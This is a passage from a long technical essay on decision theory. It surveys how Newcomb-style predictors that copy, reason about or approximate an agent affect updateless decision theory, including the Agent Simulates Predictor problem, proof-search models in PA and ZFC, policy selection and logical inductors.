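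A programmer does slightly better by designing the agent to two-box even when it sees two equal numbers, although Omega then ran the agent's own code on the same input, as in an exact call, which seems to favor one-boxing. Suppose design A one-boxes if the numbers are equal and two-boxes otherwise, while design B always two-boxes. The programmer's choice between them doesn't affect Omega's draw. If Omega draws A, an agent with design A gets $1,000,000 and an agent with design B gets $1,001,000. The two designs earn the same for every other draw, so B is better on average by $1,000 divided by the number of programs in the set.

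The post treats this as a possible problem for UDT because, under the policy view, the agent should two-box even after seeing equal numbers. One commenter says the programmer's method is UDT1.1. Another points out that Omega isn't predicting the agent at all when it draws a program at random. Every program in the set has a twin that does the opposite on equal numbers, and Omega is equally likely to draw either. This seems to explain most of the strangeness, since the problem resembles Newcomb's only after the agent has updated on an extremely unlikely match.

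### Which details a predictor can leave out

The predictor can't safely ignore the number on the wall, even though the number has nothing to do with the money. An agent that knows the predictor always calls S(0) gains by paying attention to the number. A predictor can leave out a detail without changing the recommendation if the agent will never perceive that detail. The recommendation also stays the same if the predictor fills in the detail at random or keeps the agent from learning which value it uses.

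Such details also affect whether the agent could be a simulation. If the predictor always calls S(0), an agent that sees a 7 knows it is real, so the earlier argument for one-boxing under CDT no longer applies. The simulation always sees a 0 and the real agent sees one only a tenth of the time, so a thirder who sees a 0 assigns probability 10/11 to being the simulation, and CDT recommends one-boxing. CDT then matches the best policy on every number. If the predictor instead draws its number at random, the probability of being the simulation is 1/2 whichever number the agent sees, and CDT recommends one-boxing on all ten.

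Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, applies a similar distinction to people. The careless assistant's errors are unrelated to the type of person choosing, so nobody has reason to think that they in particular can beat the game. But Neal says that a simulation that goes wrong when someone thinks of one particular argument would undermine the problem. In the ten-number example, thinking of that argument corresponds to seeing a number that the predictor never tries.

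Exploiting the predictor's blind spot adds at most $900 to what the agent would get by one-boxing on every number, and a mistake about where the blind spot is could cost it the $1 million. An agent with any real doubt about how the predictor works should therefore always one-box.

A predictor might also have only partial information about the missing details. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, Hoang (2020) considers a predictor, Omega, that has a large database instead of a copy of the player, Alice. Hoang separates the part of Alice that forms beliefs from the part that decides, so she can be uncertain about what she will do. Omega has all of her data and more. It calculates a probability ω that she will one-box, and fills the box with probability ω.

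Hoang proves that Alice's better choice depends on how much she expects the additional data to reduce Omega's uncertainty about her. If p is her own probability that she will one-box, the difference between the chance of a full box given one-boxing and given two-boxing is

a − b = Var(ω)/(p(1 − p)),

where Var(ω) is the variance she expects in Omega's estimate. If the additional data tell Omega nothing, the difference is 0 and she should two-box. If they settle the matter, it is 1 and she should one-box. Suppose p is 1/2 and she expects ω to be either 0.9 or 0.1. The difference is then 0.64, far above the one in a thousand she needs. Omega's accuracy is 82 percent in this case, not 90, because it tosses a biased coin to fill the box when it could forecast the likelier act.

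This condition concerns evidence, as in EDT. The result is the same whether the database contains a record of Alice's habits or a scan of her brain. For UDT, the predictor's data matter only if the forecast depends on what S returns.

### How much of the agent does a predictor have to copy?

Aaronson's argument about stray memories, described earlier, implies that a reliable predictor needs a complete copy of the person. His essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls such prediction "you-complete", by analogy with "complete" problems in computer science, whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.

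Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *Functional Decision Theory*, thinks that a predictor usually has to copy much less than the whole person. He distinguishes the person from their decision algorithm, a much smaller part that also exists in many other places. He imagines Omicron, a weaker predictor than Omega, which can't work out what someone would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether they would one-box. Omicron resembles the predictor that runs only the first bit of the agent's output. On this view, the shared algorithm, not the rest of the person, controls what is in the box.

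Aaronson and Soares each qualify their views in a way that brings them closer. Aaronson replied to the objection that the predictor has to forecast only one choice by saying that it also has to predict anything else the choice might be sensitive to. Soares accepts that someone who is still wavering between decision theories has much more of their full self involved in the choice. Both views are therefore compatible with the ten-number example, where the predictor needs only one call to predict an agent that ignores the wall but can't use any fixed call to predict an agent whose choice depends on every number.

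People still disagree about how much their choices depend on. One of Aaronson's commenters doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Another suggested that if Aaronson's argument for one-boxing became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Nearly everyone would then find a full box, so the commenter concluded that two-boxing would be the better choice. The best policy against the predictor that always calls S(0) is similar. The agent one-boxes when called with 0 and takes both boxes in the situation it actually faces.

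Omicron would have the same weakness if the rest of a person could overrule the algorithm. The person's algorithm would one-box, Omicron would fill the box, and the person would take both. Omicron would then be wrong about this person every time, so this cannot happen in a problem that describes Omicron as 90 percent accurate about them. An accuracy figure for a coarsened call therefore restricts what the agent can do, as well as describing the predictor. In the ten-number example, requiring the S(0) predictor to be right nine times in ten leaves the agent only 18 policies, and the best of them earns $1,000,100.

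A predictor doesn't seem to need anything close to a complete copy of the agent to be moderately accurate. Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press two keys in any order they liked, and it guessed each press correctly about 70 percent of the time from patterns in their earlier ones. That is well above the 50.05 percent at which one-boxing becomes the better choice in the noise model, although pressing keys is not much like deliberating over a million dollars.

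Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy requires a detailed simulation because a choice may depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. Neal thinks nobody can yet answer the empirical question of whether a predictor could use only coarse features of the brain. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the person.

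For a digital agent, most of this difficulty disappears. Neal notes that a predictor could copy the agent's state exactly and run the copy on a faster computer. The forecast would be perfect if the agent's surroundings were also artificial, with, for example, no video feed from outside. With a video feed, the predictor would have all of S but not all of S's input, so it would have to make a coarsened call.

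*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* argues that a lack of computing power is a smaller obstacle to prediction than a lack of information, because a predictor needs only slightly more computing power than an agent to simulate the agent's choices. A predictor with much less computing power than the agent couldn't run S to the end, even with the right input, and would have to establish what S returns without running it.

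## A weaker predictor that reasons about the agent

A predictor without enough time to run S can still reason about it. For example, someone who reads a program that doubles a whole number can tell the result will be even without running the program or knowing the number. Similarly, a predictor that understands an agent's decision theory might work out which boxes the agent will take without following all of the agent's calculations.

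Gary Drescher, whose book is the source of the transparent boxes, built a problem around such a predictor. Vladimir Slepnev published it as "Agent simulates predictor" in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The predictor has little computing power but understands how UDT agents decide. The agent uses UDT and can run the predictor's code from start to finish. One way to write such a world is:

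```
def reasoning_world():
    if short_proof_exists("agent() == 1"):   # reasons about the code
        box2 = 1000000
    else:
        box2 = 0
    return box2 + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The function short_proof_exists() checks every proof up to a modest length for one that shows, from the agent's source code, that agent() returns 1. The program calls agent() only once, when the agent takes the boxes.

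### How extra computing power loses the million

The reasoning on the two sides goes as follows.

1. The agent runs the predictor's code and learns what the opaque box holds. Call this amount B, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.
2. The agent has now calculated B, so it gives that amount probability 1 whichever output it supposes for itself. It concludes that one-boxing earns B and two-boxing earns B + $1,000.
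3. The agent therefore two-boxes, whatever B is.
4. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can follow the first three steps, because they don't depend on B. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
5. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

If the agent were too slow to run the predictor and the predictor could tell that it would one-box, it would get $1,000,000.

The agent loses the money at the second step. If it has already worked out part of the world program's run, its mathematical intuition treats that part as the same whatever the agent outputs, so the forecast no longer seems to depend on the agent. But the forecast exists only because of a general fact about how the agent decides.

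A commenter asked Slepnev what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof above a certain length earns only $1,000. Slepnev answered that the agent could find such a proof, but that his formal version of UDT had no rule for then ignoring the longer proofs.

### An approximate method without errors

Drescher's predictor works from a rough description of the agent, yet its forecasts for this agent would be correct every time. So a predictor can be much cruder than an exact call to the agent and still make no errors.

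The predictor makes errors about some other agents. If its proof system proves only truths, reasoning_world() never fills the box for an agent that two-boxes. It can only be wrong about one-boxers whose code is too complicated for a short proof that they one-box. Suppose 50 agents one-box and 50 two-box, and the predictor finds proofs for 40 of the one-boxers. It is then right about 90 of the 100 agents, with an accuracy of 80 percent for one-boxers and 100 percent for two-boxers. No mixture of agents makes both figures 90 percent. The forecast for any single deterministic agent is either always right or always wrong.

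An agent might not know whether the predictor can find a proof about it. In the earlier notation, b is then zero and a is the probability that a short proof exists if the agent one-boxes, so one-boxing is better if a is above one in a thousand. Drescher's agent does not have this uncertainty, because it can run the search itself.

We can give this predictor α = 0.9 by reversing its forecast at random one time in ten. The agent can calculate the forecast but not the reversal, so it thinks the box is full with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the forecast but not on what it does. It still two-boxes, and the predictor still forecasts this. The agent earns $101,000 on average, while a simple one-boxer that the predictor understands earns $900,000. The accuracy and payoffs are the same as in noisy_world(), where UDT recommends one-boxing. But the predictor there calls S, whereas here the agent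 calculates the forecast in a way that doesn't seem to depend on S's output.

### Two proof systems

The writer who posts as orthonormal turned Drescher's problem into two precise models. The agent gets the million in one but only $1,000 in the other. Both models use two standard systems for proving mathematical statements.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. It can describe computer programs by encoding them as numbers, and if a program finishes, PA can prove what it returns by writing out each step of the run. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the usual foundation for modern mathematics. It is stronger than PA and can prove that everything PA proves is true. If both systems are consistent, a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that PA can't prove its own consistency or ZFC's.

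In the models, one party therefore has stronger axioms but can only search proofs up to some large length N, while the other has weaker axioms but searches proofs of every length. An unlimited search that finds nothing never ends, so the second party needs a halting oracle, the imaginary device mentioned earlier that can determine whether a statement has a proof.

Both models rely on the same lemma. Let A() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A() finishes within a known number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of the statement

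A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.

ZFC proves that A() returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If A() returns 1, writing out its run gives a proof of this in PA. Conversely, if PA proves that A() returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA proves only truths. The same argument works for returning 2.

The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. It performs the act named in the first such proof it finds, and two-boxes if it finds none.

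### When the agent trusts the predictor

In the first model, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches all PA proofs. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. It leaves the box empty if it finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, or if it finds no proof either way.

The agent's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC can therefore prove that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does, and hence exactly when the box is full. Two conditional statements follow, both with proofs shorter than N if N is large enough:

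- if the agent one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000;
- if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,000.

The agent looks for $1,001,000 first. It can't find a proof that some act leads to that amount, because it would then perform the act and get less, and ZFC would have proved a falsehood. For the same reason, it can't find a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It does find a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. PA can verify the agent's finished run step by step, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent one-boxes and fills the box.

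### When the agent simulates the predictor

The second model swaps the two searches. The predictor now searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches all PA proofs.

This time the predictor's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the predictor. Whatever the predictor does, PA can prove that it does so.

- If the box is full, PA proves this, and therefore proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds that proof in its first search and two-boxes.
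- If the box is empty, PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 and two-boxing to $1,000. The agent finds nothing in its first two searches, finds the $1,000 in the third, and two-boxes.

The agent two-boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this whole argument, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
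| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs |
| Agent can prove | The box is full exactly if it one-boxes | What the box actually holds |
| Agent's choice | One-box | Two-box |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The two models diverge when the agent applies the lemma. In the first, the agent proves a link between its act and the contents of the box without being able to calculate either in advance. In the second, it can calculate the contents, so it assumes the same contents whichever act it considers. The predictor is correct in both models.

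*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, orthonormal's follow-up to these models, gets the same two results without a length limit on either side. One party uses ZFC proofs with an ordinary halting oracle instead of the limited search. The other needs a stronger oracle and uses PA together with every true statement of the form "all whole numbers have property X", where X is something a program can check for each number in finite time. The paper credits the original idea to Jessica Taylor.

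The second agent can calculate what the predictor does, but it can't prove that it will two-box. If it could, it could also prove that one-boxing leads to $1,001,000, since a false premise implies anything, and it would then one-box. The predictor can prove that the agent two-boxes because ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true.

One commenter pointed out that the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. From the agent's point of view, the predictor might be working from false theorems, so one could argue that the agent is right to two-box. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000. Proving both statements or neither would be less lopsided.

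Something besides distrust probably contributes to two-boxing, because the agent also two-boxes in a version where it can learn to trust the predictor. That version uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, notes that a logical inductor with enough time comes to trust the results of stronger proof systems, so stronger axioms no longer give the predictor a separate advantage. But Diffractor (2018), in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, explains that the standard way of making decisions with a logical inductor still leads to two-boxing. The agent occasionally tries an act at random, and the weak predictor can't foresee when. The agent learns from these experiments that two-boxing always earns a little more, so it two-boxes more and more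 often until it gets only the thousand.

### Why UDT updates on a calculation

A UDT agent leaves the thousand behind when it sees that a transparent box is full, but not when it calculates that an opaque box is full. In the transparent case, "full" is an input to S, and the agent chooses a policy that covers every input. In the opaque case, S learns the result of a simulation during its own calculation. UDT1.1 has no policy for that result because it is updateless about observations but not about logical facts.

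The natural remedy is to treat the simulated forecast as if it were an observation. A LessWrong commenter set up the problem this way, with four policies. Let x be the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for an agent that always does what is forecast, and let y be the chance that it forecasts one-boxing for an agent that always does the opposite.

| If the forecast is one-boxing | If the forecast is two-boxing | Average payoff |
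|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $1,000,000x + $1,000(1 − x) |
| Two-box | One-box | $1,001,000y |

The commenter guessed that x and y should both be zero, which makes always one-boxing the best policy. For the predictor in reasoning_world(), x is probably 1. An agent with the third policy one-boxes if the predictor finds a proof that it one-boxes, and this is easy to prove from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length implies that the predictor will find its proof if it searches long enough, and the agent then finds the box full and one-boxes. So the agent can simulate the predictor and still get the million, as long as its policy isn't to two-box regardless of the simulation's result.

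The table is easy to draw because it treats only one logical fact, the forecast, as unknown. A general theory would have to specify which facts the agent should ignore when it chooses a policy. An agent that ignored every mathematical fact couldn't work out the payoffs in the table. Another commenter raised a similar difficulty with the thousandth digit of π. A version of the agent that knows too little to calculate the digit may also know too little to analyze the problem.

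### Choosing a policy early

Demski's remedy, policy selection, has the agent choose its policy before it knows most logical facts. Suppose the agent has time to run a logical inductor for n stages. It first runs the inductor for a much smaller number of stages, f(n), which could be as small as the logarithm of n. It uses these early beliefs to pick the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs and returns an act. The agent then runs the inductor for all n stages and performs the act the policy returns.

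In Demski's version of the problem, the agent chooses its policy after running the inductor for f(n) stages, and the predictor can run the inductor for g(n) stages, where f(n) is much smaller than g(n) and g(n) is smaller than n. After f(n) stages the agent can't yet tell what the box will hold, but it can see that policies which one-box tend to get full boxes, so it chooses one of those. The predictor has enough time to reproduce this choice, so it forecasts one-boxing. By stage n the agent knows the box is full, but it still one-boxes because it follows the policy it chose earlier.

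The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its beliefs. If it puts an amount in the box proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent should always one-box. If it fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95 percent, the agent should one-box slightly more than 95 percent of the time, which earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the cutoff were 90 percent, the agent would earn about $1,000,100. The predictor would then be right about nine times in ten, but it would always forecast one-boxing, so it doesn't have α = 0.9 either.

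Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because everything depends on f, and the theory doesn't say how to choose it. If f grows too quickly, the agent has already worked out the forecast by the time it chooses a policy. If f grows too slowly, the agent chooses while its beliefs are still unreliable, and it takes a very long time to reach sensible policies. Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for such problems at the very start and decide immediately. Demski replied that the agent's initial beliefs are too poor for it even to recognize the problem.

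In a more recent discussion of the post, Richard Ngo proposed using a still earlier stage to decide how later beliefs should guide the choice. Martín Soto objected that extra stages only move the trade-off between choosing too early, after updating on too little information, and choosing too late, after updating on too much. Nobody can find the right stopping point in general without already knowing which information to update on. Soto thinks the choice has to depend on the problems an agent is likely to face. This seems right, but it rules out only a universal rule. There could still be a good rule for predictors like Drescher's.

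Policy selection also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. But if it crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches a proof, again using Löb's theorem, that the agent eventually stops crossing except when it experiments. A slower f doesn't help, because the agent eventually finds the proof as long as f keeps growing. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that it needed more careful checking.

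Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, had already looked for a way to make the agent decide early. The predictor tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it fails. During the first part of its search, the agent two-boxes if it proves that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The predictor would then have proved something false, so if its proof system is sound, the agent can't prove that forecast in that time. The agent might still prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and it could then act on this early enough for the weak predictor to follow its reasoning.

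Dai objected that a simulation of the predictor is a proof of what it will predict, and that the agent has time to find this proof. Nesov answered that the agent would decide long before finding it. Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to avoid predicting. Nesov tentatively suggested all of them, if their dependence on the agent's action could still be proved. He left as an open problem whether the agent and predictor would really one-box.

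### Learning that one-boxing pays

Another approach is to let the agent learn from repeated games. Kosoy argued for this in an exchange with Demski and distinguished two kinds of weak predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that one-boxing for long enough leads to full boxes, and settles on one-boxing. If the predictor analyzes only the agent's source code, the agent settles on two-boxing.

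Demski's first objection concerned agents that care much less about later rounds than about the present one. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and brings $1 million in the next round, which is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. An agent that discounts more steeply than this takes both boxes every time, although it would like to have been an agent that predictably one-boxes. Kosoy replied that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers the immediate gain.

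Demski then changed the example so that the agent and the predictor both think for a while before the first round. The predictor may then be right from the start, and a predictable one-boxer earns more even in the first round, so steep discounting can't justify two-boxing. The same difficulty arises in the last round the agent expects to play, and a predictable last round can undo cooperation in earlier rounds.

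Kosoy doubted that a predictor could be so much weaker than the agent and still be right in the first round. The agent could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicted, and in any case would have to learn somehow that the predictor was reliable. Demski agreed that the agent could make itself unpredictable, but saw no reason for it to do so. The agent could use part of its thinking time to practice on smaller problems of the same kind, and discover that deciding early is often better.

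Kosoy then included this idea in a model where the predictor sees the agent's state at the beginning of each round and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds if the agent doesn't run any program that takes too much computation for the predictor to copy. Otherwise, the predictor may default to forecasting two-boxing. The agent can learn the hypothesis that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if the agent avoids such programs and one-boxes.

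This hypothesis is incomplete, since it doesn't cover what happens if the agent does something else. But infra-Bayesian agents can use incomplete hypotheses. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the real environment only has to be in the set of possibilities a hypothesis allows, and the agent is then sure of at least the expected utility the hypothesis guarantees. Here the guarantee is the million. The agent can also learn exactly how the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's state, but that hypothesis guarantees only the thousand, so it doesn't change the agent's choice.

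This answers the original problem well if there are many rounds and the agent's choice of which programs to run is part of its action. It doesn't settle what a UDT agent should do in a single encounter with a predictor that has only read the agent's code. The agent would have to learn from other cases, as Demski suggests, or start with a prior that already favors being easy to predict.

Asymptotic decision theory, the subject of Diffractor's post, also learns to one-box. The agent has a list of functions that might describe its environment, each of which takes a whole strategy as input. It discards functions whose expected results don't match what actually happens. From the rest, it picks the one that predicts the highest payoff and follows the best strategy for it. In the true function, "always one-box" earns the million and "always two-box" earns the thousand, because the function also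 feeds the strategy to the predictor. The agent doesn't need random experiments to learn this. However, it can fail badly if the list of functions is infinite, because there may always be another function that predicts better results next time. Diffractor also reports that an agent using the theory doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

### Is the problem fair?

Some people think that two-boxing is correct here, or that the problem shows nothing about UDT. An early objection on LessWrong was that the predictor is like a rock with "two-box" written on it. On this view, if the agent's decision has no effect on the forecast, the agent should take both boxes, and it looks foolish only because the problem stipulates an unfavorable rock. Kosoy made a similar joke about a one-line program that always defects, with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will defect. Demski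 accepted that some predictors must be too weak for the agent to care about.

A commenter answered the rock objection thirteen years later but still considered the problem open. Unlike a rock, the predictor reasons from the fact that the agent will simulate it and update on the result, so it might forecast one-boxing if the agent had a different decision theory. This answer shows that the agent's decision theory matters, but not that one-boxing is better for an agent that has already simulated an empty box. If that agent one-boxed at the last moment, contrary to the predictor's proof, it would get nothing.

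Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no decision theory can do well in a problem set up so that agents do badly simply for using that theory, but that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris_Leong doubts that Drescher's problem meets this standard, because the predictor can forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms. Slepnev agreed that it doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, and Drescher's problem didn't fit any of them.

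Another reply is that the problem becomes fair if it repeats and the predictor is a logical inductor. Such a predictor eventually learns what the agent does, whatever the agent's source code, so only the agent's policy matters. This is a good defense of the repeated version, but it doesn't settle whether a single encounter is fair.

Dai asked what purpose a definition of fairness would serve if it excluded a problem that a better theory might solve. Chris_Leong suspected that doing well on such problems would mean doing badly on others. Dai preferred to look for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems that people and AI systems will face, and thought Drescher had distilled this problem from bargaining.

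Gram_Stone's *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the game Dai had in mind from Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict any number they write, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

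The human's advantage doesn't require a perfect predictor. Gram_Stone considers a smaller game in which the numbers can't add up to more than 3, and the human chooses between writing 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns $1 for certain. Writing 2 earns $2 if the agent predicts it and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average if the agent is right more than half the time. If the agent is right nine times in ten and the human writes 2, the human earns $1.80 on average and the agent earns $0.90.

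Several commenters thought this was just the power of commitment, since a player who openly writes 9 and leaves the room gets the same result. That comparison suggests that deciding early won't always help. In Drescher's problem the predictor has no stake in the outcome, so an agent that makes itself easy to predict gets the million without reducing anyone else's payoff. In the bargaining game, though, both players may want to decide first, and if both commit to 9, neither gets anything.

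## A predictor with a different but related program

A predictor can also fill the box without running S at all. Suppose it runs another program, T, and uses T's output as its forecast. If neither program takes any input, the world program is:

```
def related_world():
    box2 = 1000000 if T() == 1 else 0         # the predictor runs T
    return box2 + (1000 if S() == 2 else 0)   # the agent takes the boxes
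```

S appears only once, where the agent takes the boxes. An agent that replaces this call with 1 and then with 2 finds that two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whatever T returns. This answer is right if T is unrelated to S but wrong if T always returns the same value as S, so the agent needs to know how the two programs are related.

The closest relation between the predictor's program and the agent's is equivalence. In Nesov's example, world2(), the predictor runs agent2(), which the agent knows computes the same output as agent(), though the two functions may have nothing else in common. If the agent can prove that they return the same value, it can also prove that returning 1 leads to $1,000,000 and returning 2 leads to $1,000, so it one-boxes. The predictor is never wrong, just as if it had called agent() itself.

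Another version, world3(action), takes the agent's action as a parameter but still runs agent2() to make the prediction. The decision problem is the same, but the parameter can mislead the agent into thinking that its output affects the world only through that parameter. Nesov's remedy is to replace the parameter with the agent's code, ignore where the code was inserted, and work out every dependence from scratch.

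In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov extended this to a world program that calls agent1() and agent2(), one to fill the box and the other to take it, while the agent knows its own code as agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three are equivalent, it decides exactly as before, even though the world program no longer contains the agent. *Towards a New Decision Theory* distinguishes the "computational consequences" of an output, which are its effects on programs that call S, from its "logical consequences", which also include its effects on programs that call something logically related to S.

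### Proving that two programs agree

*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a LessWrong post from 2012, describes how an agent might look for such proofs. (ADT, ambient decision theory, is Nesov's name for his version of UDT.) The post divides the agent into three modules. The Simulator runs a function for a limited number of steps to see what it returns. The Correlator compares two functions' source code and searches for a proof that they return the same value. The Executive gives tasks to the other two until it can connect each act with a payoff.

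An agent without a Correlator two-boxes. It can't find its output by simulating itself, because the simulated agent would also simulate itself, without end. If T has the same source code as the agent, the agent can't finish running T either. It therefore treats T's output as unknown, with some probability distribution, and two-boxing pays more under every such distribution. The post proposes this as a definition of CDT for programs.

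A commenter asked what such an agent would do if the world program called the same function twice, as Slepnev's does. The post's author replied that even a CDT agent would then know it influences both calls, and would one-box. On this account, Slepnev's program doesn't separate CDT from UDT, and to separate them the predictor's function needs a different name, even if its source code is the same.

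The author also suggested that running code and comparing source code might be enough to find every connection. The commenter's counterexample used two functions, f() and g(), that are too slow to run. To see that f() + g() equals g() + f(), an agent has to know that the order of addition doesn't matter. The author derived that rule by comparing definitions, but agreed that the agent would need to apply such methods to code that appears nowhere in the world program. No Correlator can always succeed, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

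If T is fast enough, the agent could run it. But then it knows what the box holds and two-boxes, like the agent in the previous section that simulates a weaker predictor. Slepnev's agent can't both run T and prove that T matches S. If it proved that T returns 1 and that S returns whatever T returns, it would have proved that S returns 1. It could then also prove the five-million theorem described earlier and would two-box, but a sound proof system rules out two-boxing after proving that S returns 1. A commenter on Nesov's post gives the general rule that an agent doesn't take an action if it proves that it will and has time to extend the proof a little.

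The order of the agent's steps therefore matters. The 2012 post proposes that the Executive start with small limits on simulation and proof length and raise them gradually. If the weaker predictor has almost the same source code as the agent, the Correlator should find the match before the Simulator has finished running the predictor. This is a plausible way to get the million from Drescher's predictor, but the post doesn't prove that the search would go in that order.

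### Whose job is it to find the link?

In 2010, commenters on AlephNeil's summary of UDT were confused about whether UDT looks for related programs. Nesov had said that UDT doesn't search the environment for copies of the agent, and only accepts a problem statement that lists the agent's locations. AlephNeil then asked whether UDT would two-box in a version of Newcomb's problem that contains OmegaPredict(T) instead of OmegaPredict(S), where T has the same source code as S. AlephNeil also wondered whether the agent's mathematical intuition should at least notice that two programs have the same source code.

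Nesov first answered that UDT can't settle this, and that whoever writes the problem has to decide "manually", before giving the problem to the agent, whether the same code under a different label counts as the agent. On that reading, a UDT agent two-boxes against T unless the problem's author has marked T as a copy.

Dai replied that the theory was never meant to work that way. S knows its own source code and should handle copies, predictions and other logically related objects without anyone pointing them out. Dai added that the way it does this "apparently has problems that I don't know how to solve". Nesov accepted the correction and agreed that finding the points of control is part of what the mathematical intuition does, as AlephNeil had supposed. Later that year, Nesov argued for Dai's position in the post with agent2().

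This relies heavily on the mathematical intuition. In another LessWrong discussion, a critic of UDT1 showed the difficulty by comparing two world programs for the same story. In one, the predictor's forecast changes with the agent's output, while in the other, the predictor runs a fixed program that happens to give the same answer. Suppose S and T both return 1 in related_world(), and somebody replaces T() with the constant 1.

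| Output supposed for S | T always matches S | Constant 1 in place of T() |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (what S returns) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The two programs differ only in what would happen if S returned something it doesn't return, and this difference decides whether one-boxing is better. The critic worried that UDT assumes its conclusion when somebody picks the first program over the second. One reply was that a problem that allows both translations is underspecified. Dai replied that Omega has somehow given the agent enough evidence about which world program it is in. Neither reply fully answers the worry. S is a fixed piece of code in Dai's scheme, so even an agent that knows the right program still has to judge what T would return if S returned 2.

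### Ninety percent as a degree of belief

T may match S on only some inputs. If the agent knows which ones, it can treat T as an exact predictor on those inputs, though T may be useless on the rest, as with the number on the wall. Now suppose T returns the same output as S on nine of ten equally likely inputs and the opposite on the tenth, and the agent can't tell which input is the exception. The agent should then be 90 percent sure of a match whichever act it considers. Until the agent discovers the exception, it can treat the program as one that calls S exactly and randomly reverses the result one time in ten.

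A looser relation holds when T only tends to agree with S. T could be an early draft of S, for example, or a program that another team wrote for the same kind of problem. If both programs are deterministic and take no input, their outputs match on every run or on none, so the 90 percent can only be a credence, or degree of belief, that the two programs agree.

In Dai's scheme, such numbers come from the mathematical intuition module. Let a be the probability it gives to T returning 1 on the supposition that S returns 1, and let b be the corresponding probability on the supposition that S returns 2. The agent should one-box if

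(a − b)M > K,

as with a predictor that makes random errors. In noisy_world(), though, a programmer wrote the error rate into the code. Here a and b express the agent's uncertainty about mathematics.

A single credence that the programs agree doesn't determine a and b. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will one-box and 90 percent sure that T returns 1, so it is about 90 percent sure that the programs agree. If it thinks T's output has nothing to do with its own, a and b are both 0.9. One-boxing then earns $900,000 on average and two-boxing earns $901,000, so the agent two-boxes, and its credence in agreement drops to 10 percent. If it instead thinks T would probably match S either way, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, two-boxing earns only $101,000 on average and the agent one-boxes. A credence in agreement therefore represents α = 0.9 only if it is 0.9 both supposing the agent one-boxes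 and supposing it two-boxes.

For an agent that one-boxes, the value of b is hard to determine because it concerns an output that S doesn't return. Dai called uncertainty about mathematics an open problem, and described maximizing expected utility over such uncertainty as a temporary placeholder. Until that problem is solved, UDT's advice against T depends on numbers the theory doesn't supply. In one LessWrong discussion, a defender of UDT1 described a mathematical intuition that would lead it to the right choice in a hard case. A critic objected that the defender had picked the intuition to get the desired conclusion. The defender answered that the example was only meant to show that a successful UDT1 agent could exist. That is a fair answer, but an equally contrived intuition could make the agent two-box.

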